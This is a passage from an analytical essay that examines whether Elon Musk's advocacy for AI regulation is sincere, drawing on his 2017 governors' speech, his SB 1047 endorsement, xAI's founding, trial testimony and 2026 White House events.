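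Musk has since given an earlier date for the start of his advocacy. In August 2024 he wrote that he had been an advocate for AI regulation "for over 20 years" (Hetzner, 2024, *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*). That would mean he started by 2004, eight years before the conversation in which, on Isaacson's account, Hassabis persuaded him to take the danger seriously. No public statement from those years seems to support the claim. "Ten years" would have been accurate and still impressive. The exaggeration is a reason to be careful with the details of the Obama story, where Musk also embellished a good claim.

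### What he asked governments for

Musk made his best-known appeal for regulation on 15 July 2017, at the summer meeting of the National Governors Association in Rhode Island. He told the governors that AI was "the greatest risk we face as a civilization" and that waiting until it did harm to regulate it would be too late. *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'* (Morris, 2017) notes that AI took up only a small part of an hour that also covered driverless cars and space travel.

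Musk argued that a company pausing to check its AI was safe would face shareholders asking why its rivals were moving faster, so regulators had to make every company pause together. He said he was "against overregulation for sure", but wanted the government to act on AI "pronto".

The governors of Colorado and Arizona pressed Musk for something more specific. He replied that government should first get a better understanding of what AI developers were achieving, the Associated Press reported. This is the first stage of the plan he described to Joe Rogan a year later. It's easy to imagine him making this modest request to Obama in 2015, but a 2017 speech doesn't prove that he did.

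On 26 April 2023, ten days after his tweet about Obama, Musk met Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and other members of Congress in Washington to discuss AI regulation. He wrote afterwards that governments had come to regulate whatever affects public safety so that companies "do not cut corners". In September he returned for an AI summit at the Capitol with lawmakers and other executives, and on the same trip he also met Biden's technology aides.

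*Elon Musk has only visited the White House once during Biden's term* (Fabian, 2024) reports that a White House official confirmed Musk discussed AI with White House aides in the West Wing. By then, Musk owned an AI company and had a commercial interest in AI regulation. The 2015 meeting lacks such outside confirmation.

In August 2024, Musk supported a particular bill, which none of these meetings had required him to do. California's legislature was about to vote on SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most powerful models to write safety protocols, report security incidents and be able to shut a model down. It would also have protected whistleblowers and made companies liable if their AI ran out of control. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, opposed it. Musk wrote that it was a "tough call" that would upset some people, but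 that California "should probably pass" it. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

This endorsement is the best evidence for Musk as an advocate of AI regulation. SB 1047 would have imposed binding duties, and Hetzner thought it would probably have affected xAI, which had just opened a large computing cluster in Memphis. It's hard to see the bill as a weapon against Musk's rivals. It would also have burdened OpenAI, which he was suing, but xAI was the younger company and would have had to meet the same requirements. A fairer criticism is that he gave his support late, in the last week of the session, and in the end lost nothing by it.

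### Whether he put AI ahead of his companies

The 2017 governors' meeting is also the closest thing to a test of whether Musk leaves business out of his conversations with officials, and on that occasion he didn't. Many states had laws that stopped carmakers from selling directly to customers, which is how Tesla sells its cars, and the Associated Press reported that Musk asked some governors to lift them.

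Louisiana's governor, John Bel Edwards, had recently signed a law that Tesla said blocked it from selling cars in the state. Edwards said Tesla asked for a one-on-one meeting between him and Musk. The meeting was short, and Edwards said he told Musk to come to Louisiana and work out a compromise with the car dealers. Representatives of the governors of Rhode Island and Connecticut confirmed that direct sales had also come up in the governors' private meetings with Musk. Musk didn't mention the direct-sales laws in his public remarks.

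With the governors, Musk warned about AI on stage and discussed Tesla's problems in private, whereas he says he used his private meeting with Obama to talk about AI and left Tesla out. The comparison isn't exact, because governors can help change state dealership laws and presidents can't, and nobody has said whether AI also came up in the private meetings with governors. Those meetings show that he was willing to use a one-on-one meeting to help Tesla, which makes it harder to accept on his word alone that he didn't do so in 2015, though they don't show that he lobbied Obama.

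Meeting officials about business is a proper part of a chief executive's job, and in January 2023 Musk discussed electric vehicle production with two of Biden's advisers, John Podesta and Mitch Landrieu. This just suggests that he had both AI and business to raise with officials and chose between them depending on whom he was seeing.

The events of spring 2023 look worse for him. He incorporated X.AI Corp on 9 March, according to a Nevada filing reported by the Associated Press. Later that month he signed a Future of Life Institute open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. In April, the same month he wrote the tweet about Obama, he gave the new company's team its first goals, which Isaacson lists as a bot that writes code, a chatbot to compete with OpenAI's, and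 eventually artificial general intelligence.

Musk didn't technically break the pause he had asked for. xAI had just started and had nothing close to GPT-4, so the pause didn't cover it. But the pause would have helped him by holding OpenAI back while xAI caught up. Musk gave Isaacson a different explanation that March, saying he needed to focus on making AI safe and "that's why I'm starting an AI company."

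Someone who believes that other companies will build dangerous AI whatever he does may reasonably want to build a safer version himself, and Altman had used much the same argument to interest Musk in OpenAI. But in spring 2023 Musk would have wanted a pause whether he cared most about safety or about xAI, so his support for one doesn't show which mattered more to him. In May 2015 he had no AI company to protect, so if he did spend an hour asking Obama for AI regulation and never mentioned SpaceX, that would be better evidence of his motives than anything he did in 2023.

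### Savitt's argument about control

Savitt argued at the trial that Musk had been at least as interested in profiting from artificial general intelligence as anyone at OpenAI, and he mocked the idea of Musk as "the paladin of safety and regulation". He didn't dispute that AI was dangerous. Axios reported that, over hours of questioning, he implied that Musk's concerns about safety seemed to grow whenever someone else was in charge.

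Much of Musk's history fits this. When he tried to stop Google from buying DeepMind at the end of 2013, he told Hassabis that the future of AI "should not be controlled by Larry [Page]". Google's leaders then gave him a seat on a safety council, which met once, at SpaceX. He dismissed it as worthless. By 2018 he was trying to persuade Altman to make OpenAI part of Tesla. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, Altman testified that Musk had pushed for either a merger with Tesla or a controlling stake, and had wanted his control to pass to his children after his death.

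Altman was a defendant, so his testimony warrants as much caution as Musk's. But in 2023, before Musk sued, Isaacson described the proposed merger with Tesla.

Savitt's explanation is less convincing about the beginning of the story. Musk was arguing with Page about the danger of AI by the middle of 2013, when he was an investor in DeepMind and months before he heard that Google wanted to buy it. SB 1047 doesn't fit the explanation well either, since Musk supported the bill when he was in full control of xAI. Altman's comments in 2023 also support Musk, and Altman had little to gain from making them. While Musk was attacking OpenAI, Altman told the journalist Kara Swisher that Musk was "a jerk", but added, "I think he does really care".

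Both men may be right. Someone can sincerely fear AI and also believe he should control it, and concern about who controls a powerful technology is itself a concern about safety. Savitt's point counts against Musk mainly because Musk has rarely applied his worry about control to himself.

Musk answered in court by blaming profit. He said that people building artificial general intelligence should be "unencumbered by having to create financial returns", and that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money from it. He later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company. He didn't have to explain the contradiction because SpaceX, which had bought xAI, was in the quiet period before its public offering, when a company limits what it says about itself.

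Musk would have done better to repeat what he told Isaacson, that he was competing because he didn't trust the others to make AI safe. That defense would depend on xAI being unusually careful, but Page Hedley told WIRED that it had the worst practices "nearly across the board" among the leading developers. Hedley used to advise OpenAI on policy and later co-founded a group that campaigns for better safety standards. This is a campaigner's opinion, but he was comparing xAI with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, not holding it to an ideal.

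xAI has accepted some outside checks. By May 2026 it had agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test its models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*. The agreement was voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic were already taking part.

### Musk and the Trump administration

Musk spent more than $250 million helping to elect Donald Trump in 2024. Trump's party had promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, which required companies to share safety test results with the government, and Trump repealed it on his first day back in office. Musk's support for Trump suggests that AI regulation wasn't what mattered most to him in that election, but it doesn't show that he opposed the order, since he had many reasons for supporting Trump.

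In May 2026 Trump nearly signed an order of his own. The draft would have given the government access to the most powerful models for up to 90 days before their release. Developers could have refused, and the text ruled out mandatory licensing. Trump dropped the order on 21 May, just before the planned signing. Politico and others reported that his former AI adviser, the venture capitalist David Sacks, had called him that morning to object. The Washington Post reported that Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had also called and helped change his mind.

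Musk denied lobbying against the order, writing "This is false" in a post quoted in Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*. He said that Trump had spoken to him only after deciding not to sign. Meta gave a similar account of Zuckerberg's conversation. As with the Obama meeting, the public has very little evidence of what Musk and a president said in private, and the Post's report isn't enough to establish that he lobbied against the order.

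In the same denial, Musk wrote that he still didn't know what was in the order. If that's true, he can hardly have campaigned against its contents, but he was also paying little attention to the main federal plan for overseeing AI. One would expect an advocate of AI regulation to have read the draft by then, since the plan had collapsed the day before and newspapers had already obtained a copy.

*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. Review was still voluntary, and the final version cut the government's time with each model to 30 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Whoever objected in May therefore won a 12-day delay and a much shorter review.

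In an interview with The Economist that July, Musk said he wanted the leading companies to talk every few weeks about safety and to give one another a week or two with new models before release. The government would step in only if a company ignored a problem that its rivals had found. According to *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he doubted that officials without deep technical knowledge could judge whether a model was fit for release.

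This differs sharply from what he told the governors in 2017, when he argued that competition kept companies from restraining themselves. In 2026 he thought "competitors can keep each other honest." He may have decided that government would never gain the insight into AI he had been recommending since at least 2017, and he wanted his plan to start "immediately", which no law could do. But the plan would also give xAI an early look at its rivals' models, and xAI hadn't joined the Frontier Model Forum, through which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others already share information about threats.

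Musk still says that AI is dangerous. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on 12 September for companies to slow down, Musk replied on X, "Dario is right", according to AFP's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*.

Musk had another chance to press a president for regulation on 29 September, at a White House lunch to which Trump had invited the heads of the main AI companies. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes a seating chart that put Musk on Trump's left. Afterwards xAI and five other companies signed a commitment to internal controls and independent audits. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the commitment "morally binding" and that the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

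The same day, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill that would create an AI Safety Board with the power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have to give the board their new models at least 45 days before release. Senator Ted Cruz blocked the bill, saying it gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Another Republican, Josh Hawley, called for mandatory testing in a newspaper column that day.

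Musk doesn't appear to have said publicly whether he supports Warner's bill or any other federal AI bill now under discussion. Nobody has published a full account of the lunch conversation, so he may have argued for binding rules there. But in the commitment it signed that day, his company said only that "it may make sense" to turn the commitment's steps into law over time.
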